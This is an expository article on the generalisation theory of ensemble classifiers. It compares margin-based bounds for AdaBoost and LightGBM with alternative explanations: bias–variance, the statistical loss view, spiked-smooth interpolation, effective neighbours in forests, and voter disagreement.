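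To measure margins on the usual scale, they divided each tree's outputs by its largest output in absolute value and multiplied the tree's weight by the same number. This puts every tree's outputs between −1 and 1 without changing the ensemble's predictions.

On Forest Cover, AdaBoost's mean margin was 0.170 and LightGBM's was 0.028. AdaBoost's k-th smallest margin was also much larger than LightGBM's for every k at which either margin was at least 0. The 1998 bound and all its successors based on 1/γ² therefore favour AdaBoost at every share of exceptions. But AdaBoost had the higher test error, at 3.31% compared with LightGBM's 2.91%.

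Tree depth doesn't explain the result this time. LightGBM's trees were slightly deeper, with a mean depth of 13.9 against 12.4, so voter complexity, like the margins, predicts the wrong ordering of test errors. The newer bounds of Larsen and Schalburg and of Høgsgaard don't explain it either. They have the best possible rates for the cases they cover, but both still contain 1/γ², and Høgsgaard's applies only to voters that output −1 or +1.

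### Trees that output almost nothing

LightGBM's margins shrank quickly during training, even though its test error stayed the same or fell. Grønlund and colleagues traced the shrinking margins to the outputs of individual trees. On Forest Cover, only about 1 in 5,000 outputs was above 0.95 in absolute value, and most were close to zero. Each tree made a large correction for a few examples and changed the predictions for nearly all the others very little.

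Adding trees that output 0 for an example lowers its margin without making its prediction less reliable. Suppose the first tree classifies an example correctly with an output of 1, and every later tree has the same weight and outputs 0 for it. The margin γ is 1 after one round, 0.1 after ten and 0.005 after 200. A penalty proportional to 1/γ² therefore grows 40,000-fold between the first round and the 200th.

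The older proofs don't account for this because they assume that a small margin indicates disagreement, but with LightGBM it may mean that most trees abstained.

The refined 2020 bound accounts for this. Let f(x) be the output of the full vote at x, and let s(x) be the variance of a randomly drawn voter's output, which is the weighted average of (h(x) − f(x))² over the voters h. The proof is as follows.

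1. As in the 1998 proof, draw N voters according to the weights and average their outputs. At x, this small vote has mean f(x) and variance s(x)/N.
2. For the small vote to stay within about γ/2 of f(x) on nearly every example, N has to be of order s(x) ln(m)/γ². If most voters output almost nothing, this is far fewer draws than the older proofs need.
3. N also has to be at least of order ln(m)/γ. A single draw can move the average by about 1/N, so with too few draws one unusually large output could shift the small vote by more than γ.

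The resulting bound has the same form as Gao and Zhou's second bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every vote and every threshold γ satisfy

true error ≤ L + c(√(L·B′) + B′), where B′ = (max(M/γ², 1/γ) · ln m · ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/m.

Here L is the margin loss at γ, and M is the p-th root of the average of s(x)^p over the training data, with p = ½ log₂(16m). Forest Cover has m = 247,570 training examples, so p is about 11. If s(x) were 1 on 1% of those examples and 0 on the rest, M would be 0.66, while the plain average would be 0.01. M is therefore small only if the voters' outputs are close together on practically every example. M is at most 4, so up to a constant the new bound is never worse than the old one.

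On Forest Cover, M was 0.969 for AdaBoost and 0.025 for LightGBM. In 2019, Corinna Cortes, Mehryar Mohri and Dmitry Storcheus proved a related bound that is tighter for trees with small leaf values. It doesn't depend on how many training examples reach each leaf, so a few large leaf values loosen the bound even if hardly any examples reach those leaves.

### Ranking eight pairs of ensembles

Setting γ to the mean margin and ignoring all constants gives a rough check of whether the refined bound ranks the ensembles correctly. The older penalty is then 1/γ², and the refined penalty is the larger of M/γ² and 1/γ. Grønlund and colleagues also ran the experiment with stumps, so there are eight pairs to rank. Each cell gives AdaBoost first and LightGBM second.

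| Dataset and voters | Test error | Mean margin | 1/γ² | Refined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover, trees | 3.31% / 2.91% | 0.170 / 0.028 | 35 / 1,276 | 34 / 36 |
| Boone, trees | 5.89% / 5.52% | 0.311 / 0.082 | 10 / 149 | 9 / 12 |
| Higgs, trees | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.075 / 0.018 | 179 / 3,086 | 177 / 89 |
| Diabetes, trees | 26.8% / 26.0% | 0.148 / 0.142 | 46 / 50 | 44 / 11 |
| Forest Cover, stumps | 22.4% / 21.8% | 0.075 / 0.023 | 176 / 1,975 | 174 / 195 |
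| Boone, stumps | 8.17% / 7.44% | 0.138 / 0.042 | 53 / 562 | 51 / 134 |
| Higgs, stumps | 31.0% / 30.2% | 0.059 / 0.031 | 287 / 1,047 | 283 / 345 |
| Diabetes, stumps | 24.6% / 23.8% | 0.108 / 0.138 | 86 / 53 | 84 / 16 |

LightGBM had the lower test error in all eight pairs, but the older penalty is smaller for AdaBoost in seven of them, by a factor of up to 37. The refined penalty removes most of that discrepancy. On Forest Cover with trees, it is almost equal for the two ensembles, which fits their similar test errors much better.

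The mean margin is only one point in the distribution. For the large trees, Grønlund and colleagues plotted the penalty at every share of exceptions. On Forest Cover and Higgs, the refined curves put LightGBM ahead, in agreement with the test errors, while the curves for 1/γ² put AdaBoost far ahead. The refined curves therefore break the near-tie on Forest Cover in LightGBM's favour. LightGBM's 36 on Forest Cover comes from the 1/γ term, which has a smaller constant in the proof than M/γ². With the proof's constants, the comparison at the mean margin is roughly 34 to 32 in LightGBM's favour.

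The published averages support the refined bound less clearly for stumps than for large trees. At the mean margin, the refined penalty still favours AdaBoost on three of the four datasets, and on Boone by a factor of 2.6. The 1/γ term doesn't affect this comparison, so the choice of constants can't explain the result. A comparison over all thresholds might come out differently.

Even a perfect match would be limited evidence, because Grønlund and colleagues had already seen that LightGBM won and that its trees had tiny outputs when they proved a bound that is lower when outputs are tiny. LightGBM also won every comparison, so any quantity that is always lower for LightGBM would match the order equally well. The rule "smaller mean margins are better" gets seven of the eight pairs right, though it isn't a plausible theory of generalisation. Grønlund and colleagues say that their result is not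 final proof of the explanation. A harder test would be to fix the formula first and then use it to rank many ensembles from several algorithms on new datasets, including some where LightGBM loses.

### Is the refined bound below 1?

The refined bound contains an unspecified constant, but the explicit numbers in its proof allow an estimate. The proof requires at least 100 log₂(16m)/γ draws, and the bound's complexity term is at least (16 ln |H|)/m times the number of draws.

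A tree with 256 leaves has 255 tests. Counting only two options for each test, which is far too few, gives ln |H| = 177. No threshold can exceed 1, so on Forest Cover the proof needs at least 2,192 draws. The complexity term is then at least

16 × 2,192 × 177/247,570, or about 25.

With these constants, the bound is vacuous for any vote over such trees, even a unanimous one. At LightGBM's actual mean margin, the number of draws is about 243,000 and the term is about 2,800.

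Even if a much tighter proof reduced every constant to 1, the bound would probably still exceed 1 at LightGBM's mean margin. B′ would be 36 × 12.4 × 177/247,570, or 0.32, but perhaps half of the training examples have margins below the mean, so L is about 0.5 and the whole bound is about 1.2. This calculation also counts only two options per test, which is very generous. Forest Cover has ten numerical features, and LightGBM tries about 250 thresholds on each by default. With 2,500 possible tests, ln |H| is about 2,000 and B′ alone is 3.6.

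Grønlund and colleagues kept the other half of the data for testing, where an error of 2.91% gives an ordinary test-set bound of about 3.0%. The refined bound may help explain why LightGBM can do well with small margins, but it can't certify that LightGBM does well.

### Boosters that optimise margins directly

Akkerman and colleagues ran a newer, larger study. They compared AdaBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost (another gradient booster) with six methods that recompute all the voting weights after each new tree. They used 20 two-class datasets, five random splits and up to 100 trees per ensemble, and tuned one parameter of each method on validation data.

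Several of the methods optimise different features of the margin distribution. LP-Boost maximises the smallest margin but lets some examples fall below it, with a penalty. MD-Boost favours a high mean and a low variance. NM-Boost, which the paper introduces, maximises the sum of the margins with extra weight on the negative ones. The table gives the average test error over all 20 datasets for stumps and for trees of depth 5.

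| Method | Stumps | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| LP-Boost | 19.9% | 16.9% |
| MD-Boost | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| NM-Boost | 19.2% | 16.2% |
| AdaBoost | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| XGBoost | 19.3% | 16.2% |
| LightGBM | 19.8% | 16.4% |

MD-Boost had the highest average error of all nine methods at both depths, even though it optimises the mean and variance of the margins, which the C-bound depends on. NM-Boost, which also optimises margins, was among the best. Whether a method aims for large margins is thus a poor guide to its accuracy, and the details of its objective matter more. This comparison doesn't prove that MD-Boost's objective is bad, however. MD-Boost's results depended heavily on its tuning parameter, and when Chunhua Shen and Hanxi Li introduced it in 2010, it beat LP-Boost on several benchmarks.

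Akkerman and colleagues also plotted the margin distributions for two of the datasets, one on credit risk and one artificial. Neither the smallest margin nor the margin variance identified the most accurate method. When they varied AdaBoost's learning rate, which scales the weight of each new tree, the setting with the lowest margin variance was not the most accurate. They conclude that margin distributions can't fully explain the differences in accuracy between the methods.

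That conclusion is about margins on the test data, but the bounds use margins on the training data. The share of test margins below zero is the test error, so these plots show how confident each ensemble was when it was right or wrong. They don't show whether the training margins could have predicted the ranking.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a controlled test. Akkerman and colleagues trained AdaBoost ensembles of 100 trees, then used the other methods to reweight the same trees. Because the trees stayed the same, deeper trees can't explain any change in error, as they could in Breiman's comparison. The new weights lowered the test error slightly for stumps and made little difference for trees of depth 10. Grove and Schuurmans often saw the error rise when they maximised the smallest margin, so the softer objectives seem to avoid that harm. But ensembles built from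 scratch by the same methods were consistently more accurate than the reweighted ones, which suggests that much of their accuracy came from choosing different trees.

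## What else could explain why ensembles generalise?

Ranking AdaBoost and LightGBM by their margins gave the wrong order, so something else may explain why ensembles do well on new data. Most of the other explanations give no computable upper bound on the error, so they could replace margin theory as an explanation but not as a guarantee. Some also describe the same facts as margin theory in different terms.

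### Averaging away the variance

The oldest alternative explanation divides an algorithm's error into bias and variance. Suppose we trained the algorithm on endlessly many fresh samples and took a vote over the resulting classifiers. Bias is the error this vote would still make. Variance is the additional error a single classifier makes because it was trained on one particular sample. An ensemble approximates the ideal vote and so removes some of the variance, much as averaging repeated measurements reduces random error. Breiman argued that boosting, like bagging, works mainly in this way.

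The idea fits bagging fairly well, because bagging helps most with unstable algorithms such as C4.5. But bagging draws all its resamples from one training sample, and *Boosting the margin* gives an example where this limits it. Each input consists of seven noisy copies of the label, each correct with probability 0.9, and the learner picks the copy that best matches the training labels. Its error is 10%. A vote over all seven copies would err on only 0.3% of inputs, so nearly all of the error is variance. Yet with 500 training examples, bagging reduced the error only to 5.6%, while AdaBoost reduced it to 0.6%. Bagging's improvement was limited because the copies that happened to match the labels best in the original sample also did so in most of the resamples.

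Schapire and his colleagues also measured bias and variance by training each method 1,000 times on artificial data. The table gives their results for "ringnorm", a two-class task with 300 training examples, using Breiman's definitions of bias and variance. About 1.5 percentage points of each error rate come from noise that no classifier can avoid.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
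| One stump | 32.3% | 6.7% | 40.6% |
| Bagged stumps | 37.6% | 2.2% | 41.4% |
| Boosted stumps | 2.7% | 8.0% | 12.2% |
| One C4.5 tree | 1.1% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Bagged C4.5 trees | 1.1% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| Boosted C4.5 trees | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5% |

Boosting cut the stumps' error by more than two thirds even though their variance rose slightly, so variance reduction can't fully explain boosting. With C4.5, however, nearly all of the improvement came from lower variance, and boosted trees had the lowest error in the table. Boosting can evidently reduce bias or variance, depending on which accounts for more of the voters' error.

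Variance reduction also fails to explain the earlier example of an ensemble that memorised its training data. If voting only smoothed out errors, that ensemble should generalise well. It doesn't, and its tiny margins are a sign of the problem. The variance and margin explanations often overlap, though, because voters that err on different examples lower the variance of the vote and also leave few examples with margins near zero.

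### Minimising a loss

Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed the "statistical view" of boosting in 2000. Write F(x) for AdaBoost's weighted sum α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x), before dividing by the total of the αₜ. Each round adds a term that reduces the exponential loss, which is the average of e^(−yF(x)) over the training examples. Over the whole population, the function with the lowest exponential loss is

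F(x) = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that an input x has the label +1. The sign of this function is the best possible prediction, and its size reveals p. AdaBoost therefore resembles logistic regression, fitted one term at a time.

This view led to gradient boosting, the family that includes LightGBM, which extends the same procedure to other losses. The view also suggests the usual statistical precautions against overfitting, such as simple voters, small steps (for example, multiplying every αₜ by 0.1) and early stopping. Peter Bartlett and Mikhail Traskin proved in 2007 that, with a suitable set of voters, AdaBoost's error approaches the lowest possible error as m grows if it stops after m^(1−ε) rounds, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1. The result holds only in the limit, so it gives no guarantee for a particular dataset. The stopping rule is also permissive, allowing about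 2,100 rounds with 5,000 examples and ε = 0.1.

Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, tested the precautions on artificial data. Their inputs were random points with 20 coordinates between 0 and 1. The label depended on whether the first five coordinates summed to more than 2.5, and it was flipped with probability 0.1. AdaBoost, trained on 200 examples for 1,000 rounds with eight-leaf trees, had a test error of 24.6%. The table shows how each change affected that error over 100 repetitions.

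| Change | Rise in test error, in points | Runs in which plain AdaBoost did better |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps instead of trees | 3.1 | 96 |
| LogitBoost, which minimises the logistic loss | 3.1 | 96 |
| Steps one tenth as large | 2.1 | 95 |
| At least 15 examples in every leaf | 0.5 | 67 |

Every precaution against overfitting made the result worse. The exponential loss on held-out data rose throughout the run while the error rate fell, so stopping when the loss began to rise would have ended training after one round. In another experiment, the labels were pure noise, with 20% in the minority class. AdaBoost with 256-leaf trees at first overfitted the 5,000 training examples, but after 1,000 rounds its error had fallen to 20.0%, the lowest possible, compared with 21.2% for a single tree.

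The journal printed six replies, and some weaken these results. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani reran the main experiment and found that stumps with small steps did best. Mease and Wyner answered that this holds only if the algorithm stops before about 600 rounds, and a user would have to know to stop by then. Kristin Bennett traced LogitBoost's decline to a numerical failure when the loss is nearly zero. Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov produced a counterexample with points on five concentric circles, where AdaBoost's error began to rise after a few dozen rounds. By round 800, AdaBoost was barely better than the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. Adding eight irrelevant features removed the overfitting, which is hard to explain if complexity alone causes overfitting.

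Freund and Schapire raised a more basic objection to the statistical view. If a vote classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all the αₜ by a large enough constant brings its exponential loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing any prediction. A loss near zero therefore implies only that the training error is zero, and can't explain why the test error continues to fall. The multiplication doesn't change the margins, because they are divided by the sum of the αₜ.

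Wyner had already tried the opposite change in 2002, doubling every αₜ as the algorithm ran. This keeps the exponential loss constant. For a voter with a weighted error of 0.2, the doubled step multiplies the weight of the misclassified examples by 4 and divides the weight of the others by 4, so the total weight stays at 0.2 × 4 + 0.8/4 = 1. The modified algorithm performed about as well as AdaBoost. This result counts against the statistical view, but it also raises a difficulty for margin theory, because the proof that AdaBoost produces large margins relies on the total weight shrinking in every round.

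Freund and Schapire argued that stumps overfitted in the noisy experiment because their margins were small, while the trees' larger margins outweighed their greater complexity. Bennett checked one run of the same experiment without label noise. The trees again had larger margins, but the stumps did as well or better, and Mease and Wyner had found that stumps did better in 81 of 100 such runs. Margin theory is consistent with this result because stumps are simpler. But its bounds are too loose to determine whether margin size or complexity should matter more, so the theory predicted neither the noisy nor the noise-free result.

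For AdaBoost, the margin account and the statistical view are closer than the dispute suggests. The derivation of its large margins starts from the exponential loss, and the disagreement is mostly about when to stop and how large the trees should be. The statistical view does not explain why random forests work, because a forest grows its trees independently and does not minimise a loss over the whole ensemble.

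### Noise that stays local

AdaBoost with large trees and random forests are very different algorithms, but both usually fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) conjecture in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* that both algorithms succeed for the same reason. A deep tree can fit a wrong label by isolating the example in a thin strip of the input space. Different trees use different strips, so the majority outvotes the wrong trees at most nearby points, and the error remains only in a tiny region around the mislabelled example. Wyner and his colleagues call the resulting classifier "spiked-smooth".

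They tested this on pure noise, with 20% of the labels flipped, so the best rule is to predict the majority label everywhere. The table shows how often each classifier predicted something else on new inputs.

| Training data | Nearest neighbour | AdaBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 examples, 2 features | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| 5,000 examples, 20 features | about 20% | 0.08% | 0.01% |

All three methods fit the flipped labels, but only the nearest-neighbour rule lets each one affect a large region. In the 20-feature experiment, AdaBoost's predictions differed from the best rule's on 14.3% of new inputs after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000. In an experiment with a real pattern (a circle) and 10% label noise, AdaBoost and the forest had error rates of about 13%, while a pruned tree, too simple to trace the circle, had 18%.

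The local account also explains why AdaBoost improves after it has fitted the training data. Wyner and colleagues split the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100 and found that each block, used alone, classified every training example correctly. A long run of AdaBoost is roughly a vote over ten classifiers that all fit the training data but make different mistakes elsewhere. Breiman suspected something similar in 1999, writing that "in its later stages AdaBoost is emulating a random forest". In a five-feature example, the correlation between the blocks' errors averaged 0.49 for AdaBoost, compared with 0.81 for similar parts of a random forest and 0.92 for bagged trees. Lower correlation lets more errors cancel, but Wyner and colleagues saw this pattern in only a few datasets and could not say when it holds.

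Stumps can't isolate a mislabelled example, because each one divides the whole input space in two. The local account therefore fits both of Mease and Wyner's results. Large trees did better than stumps when some labels were wrong, and worse when none were.

Evidence from real data is weaker. The phoneme dataset contains 5,404 recorded vowels, each to be classified as nasal or oral. Flipping 100 training labels raised the test error from 9.0% to 10.2% for AdaBoost, from 9.4% to 10.0% for a random forest, and from 10.5% to 12.6% for the nearest-neighbour rule. Both ensembles lost less accuracy than the nearest-neighbour rule, but AdaBoost still lost more than half as much.

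Random label noise is a difficult case for margin bounds. If 20% of labels are randomly flipped, no classifier can have an error below 0.20 on new data. AdaBoost's training error is zero, so in any valid margin bound the fraction of low-margin examples and the penalty must add up to at least 0.20. In the 20-feature experiment, AdaBoost's error was about 0.2005, while a nearest-neighbour rule would have an error of 0.32. To explain why AdaBoost did so well, a bound would have to be accurate to within a few hundredths, and the margin bounds with known constants are far less accurate than that.

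The local account doesn't logically conflict with the margin account, but it uses information that margins leave out, namely how far each training example's influence extends. It provides no guarantee, because Wyner and his colleagues didn't define "spiked-smooth" formally, so no bound could yet be based on it.

### Forests as weighted averages

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) made the idea measurable in *Why do Random Forests Work?*. They consider trees that predict the average label of the training examples in a leaf. A forest averages its trees, so its prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. A fully grown tree puts all the weight on one training example, like the nearest-neighbour rule. If two such trees place a new input with different training examples, averaging the trees gives each example a weight of one half.

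The effective number of neighbours is 1 divided by the average, over a set of inputs, of the sum of the squared weights. It is 1 for a single fully grown tree, and 2 if two examples always share the weight equally. A larger number means a smoother prediction.

Curth and her colleagues grew such forests on 500 artificial examples with five features, training every tree on all 500. On the training inputs, the effective number of neighbours was exactly 1, however many trees the forest had. On new inputs, it rose as they added trees or made the trees more random. The larger the gap between these two numbers, the more spiked-smooth the forest is. Adding trees lowered the test error or left it unchanged, but too much randomness raised it.

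Their results correct one part of the earlier account by showing that forests don't need to fit every training label to work well. Forests whose trees had at most 100, 200 or 500 leaves had almost the same test error, although their training errors differed widely. The same gap appeared with gradient boosting, but its predictions became less smooth as the ensemble grew.

Curth and colleagues also question the standard claim that forests only reduce variance. Averaged over the random construction, a forest and a single tree make the same prediction, so under the usual definition they have the same bias, and any improvement counts as lower variance. But forests beat single trees on new inputs even when the training labels contain no noise. They argue that part of the gain, though counted as lower variance, arises because a forest can represent functions that no single tree can.

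Margins alone can't explain why adding trees helps the forests grown on the full training set. Suppose that the fully grown trees vote on labels instead of averaging numbers. Unless two identical inputs have different labels, every tree is right on every training example, so every training margin is 1, whether the forest has one tree or 500. A bound that uses only the margins, the number of examples and the complexity of H therefore has the same value for both forests, although the larger one does better on new data. In the main experiments the trees predicted numbers, but Curth and her colleagues repeated their analyses on real datasets that included classification tasks. Standard forests are less extreme, because each tree is grown without some of the training examples and the margins vary.

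The effective number of neighbours can be computed without test labels, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the error. It applies to bagging, forests and gradient boosting with trees that average labels. It doesn't apply to AdaBoost, whose voters output labels rather than averages.

### Disagreement between voters

Another account asks only how much a vote improves on its average member. Let G be the Gibbs error and D the disagreement between two randomly drawn voters. Theisen and colleagues, in *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023), relate the improvement to the ratio D/G. For two classes, their result is

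D/G − 1 ≤ (G − error of the vote)/G ≤ D/G.

The upper limit holds because a randomly drawn voter differs from the majority no more often than it differs from another random voter. Voting therefore can't improve accuracy much when the classifiers are nearly identical. The improvement depends on how large disagreement is relative to error, so voting may help little if the voters disagree on 20% of inputs but each errs on 40%.

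The lower limit requires the ensemble to be "competent", which means that narrow wins are at least as common as narrow defeats: for every γ, margins between 0 and γ must be at least as common as margins between −γ and 0. Let W be the total weight of the voters that are wrong on an example. The proof pairs each example the vote gets wrong, where W is at least ½, with one it gets right, where the wrong voters' weight is at least 1 − W. The squares of these two weights sum to at least ½, so the vote's error is at most twice the joint error of two voters, which is half the second-order bound. With K classes, the theorem guarantees an improvement once D/G exceeds (3K − 4)/(2K − 2), which is 1 for two classes and 1.44 for ten.

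We can check two cases using the averages that Masegosa and colleagues published for their random forests. On CodRNA, the average tree errs on 8.5% of examples and two trees disagree on about 10.5%, so the ratio of disagreement to error is 1.2. If the forest is competent, its error is at most 6.5%, and its test error was 4%. On Adult, the ratio is 0.83, and the theorem guarantees no improvement. Voting still reduced the error from 21% to 17%, a smaller relative gain than on CodRNA. The dataset with the higher ratio did gain more, but two cases are only an illustration.

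Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) report in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* that disagreement is less useful for finding individual mistakes. They simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members and assumed a reviewer could check a tenth of the decisions. Selecting the decisions with the most disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than selecting those whose average prediction had the highest entropy (the most uncertainty). Their ensemble members output probabilities, which can vary widely without changing the decision. For plain votes over two classes, both scores depend only on how close the vote is, so they would select the same decisions.

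The theorem covers any weighted vote, whether it comes from bagging, a forest or AdaBoost. It gives a computable guarantee only if the user can establish competence, which depends on the margins on new data. Nor does it conflict with margin theory, because for two classes

D/G = (1 − mean squared margin)/(1 − mean margin),

with both means over the whole population. Disagreement is thus another way to summarise margins, as it is in the C-bound. It explains why a vote beats its average voter, but not why good performance on the training data should carry over to new data.
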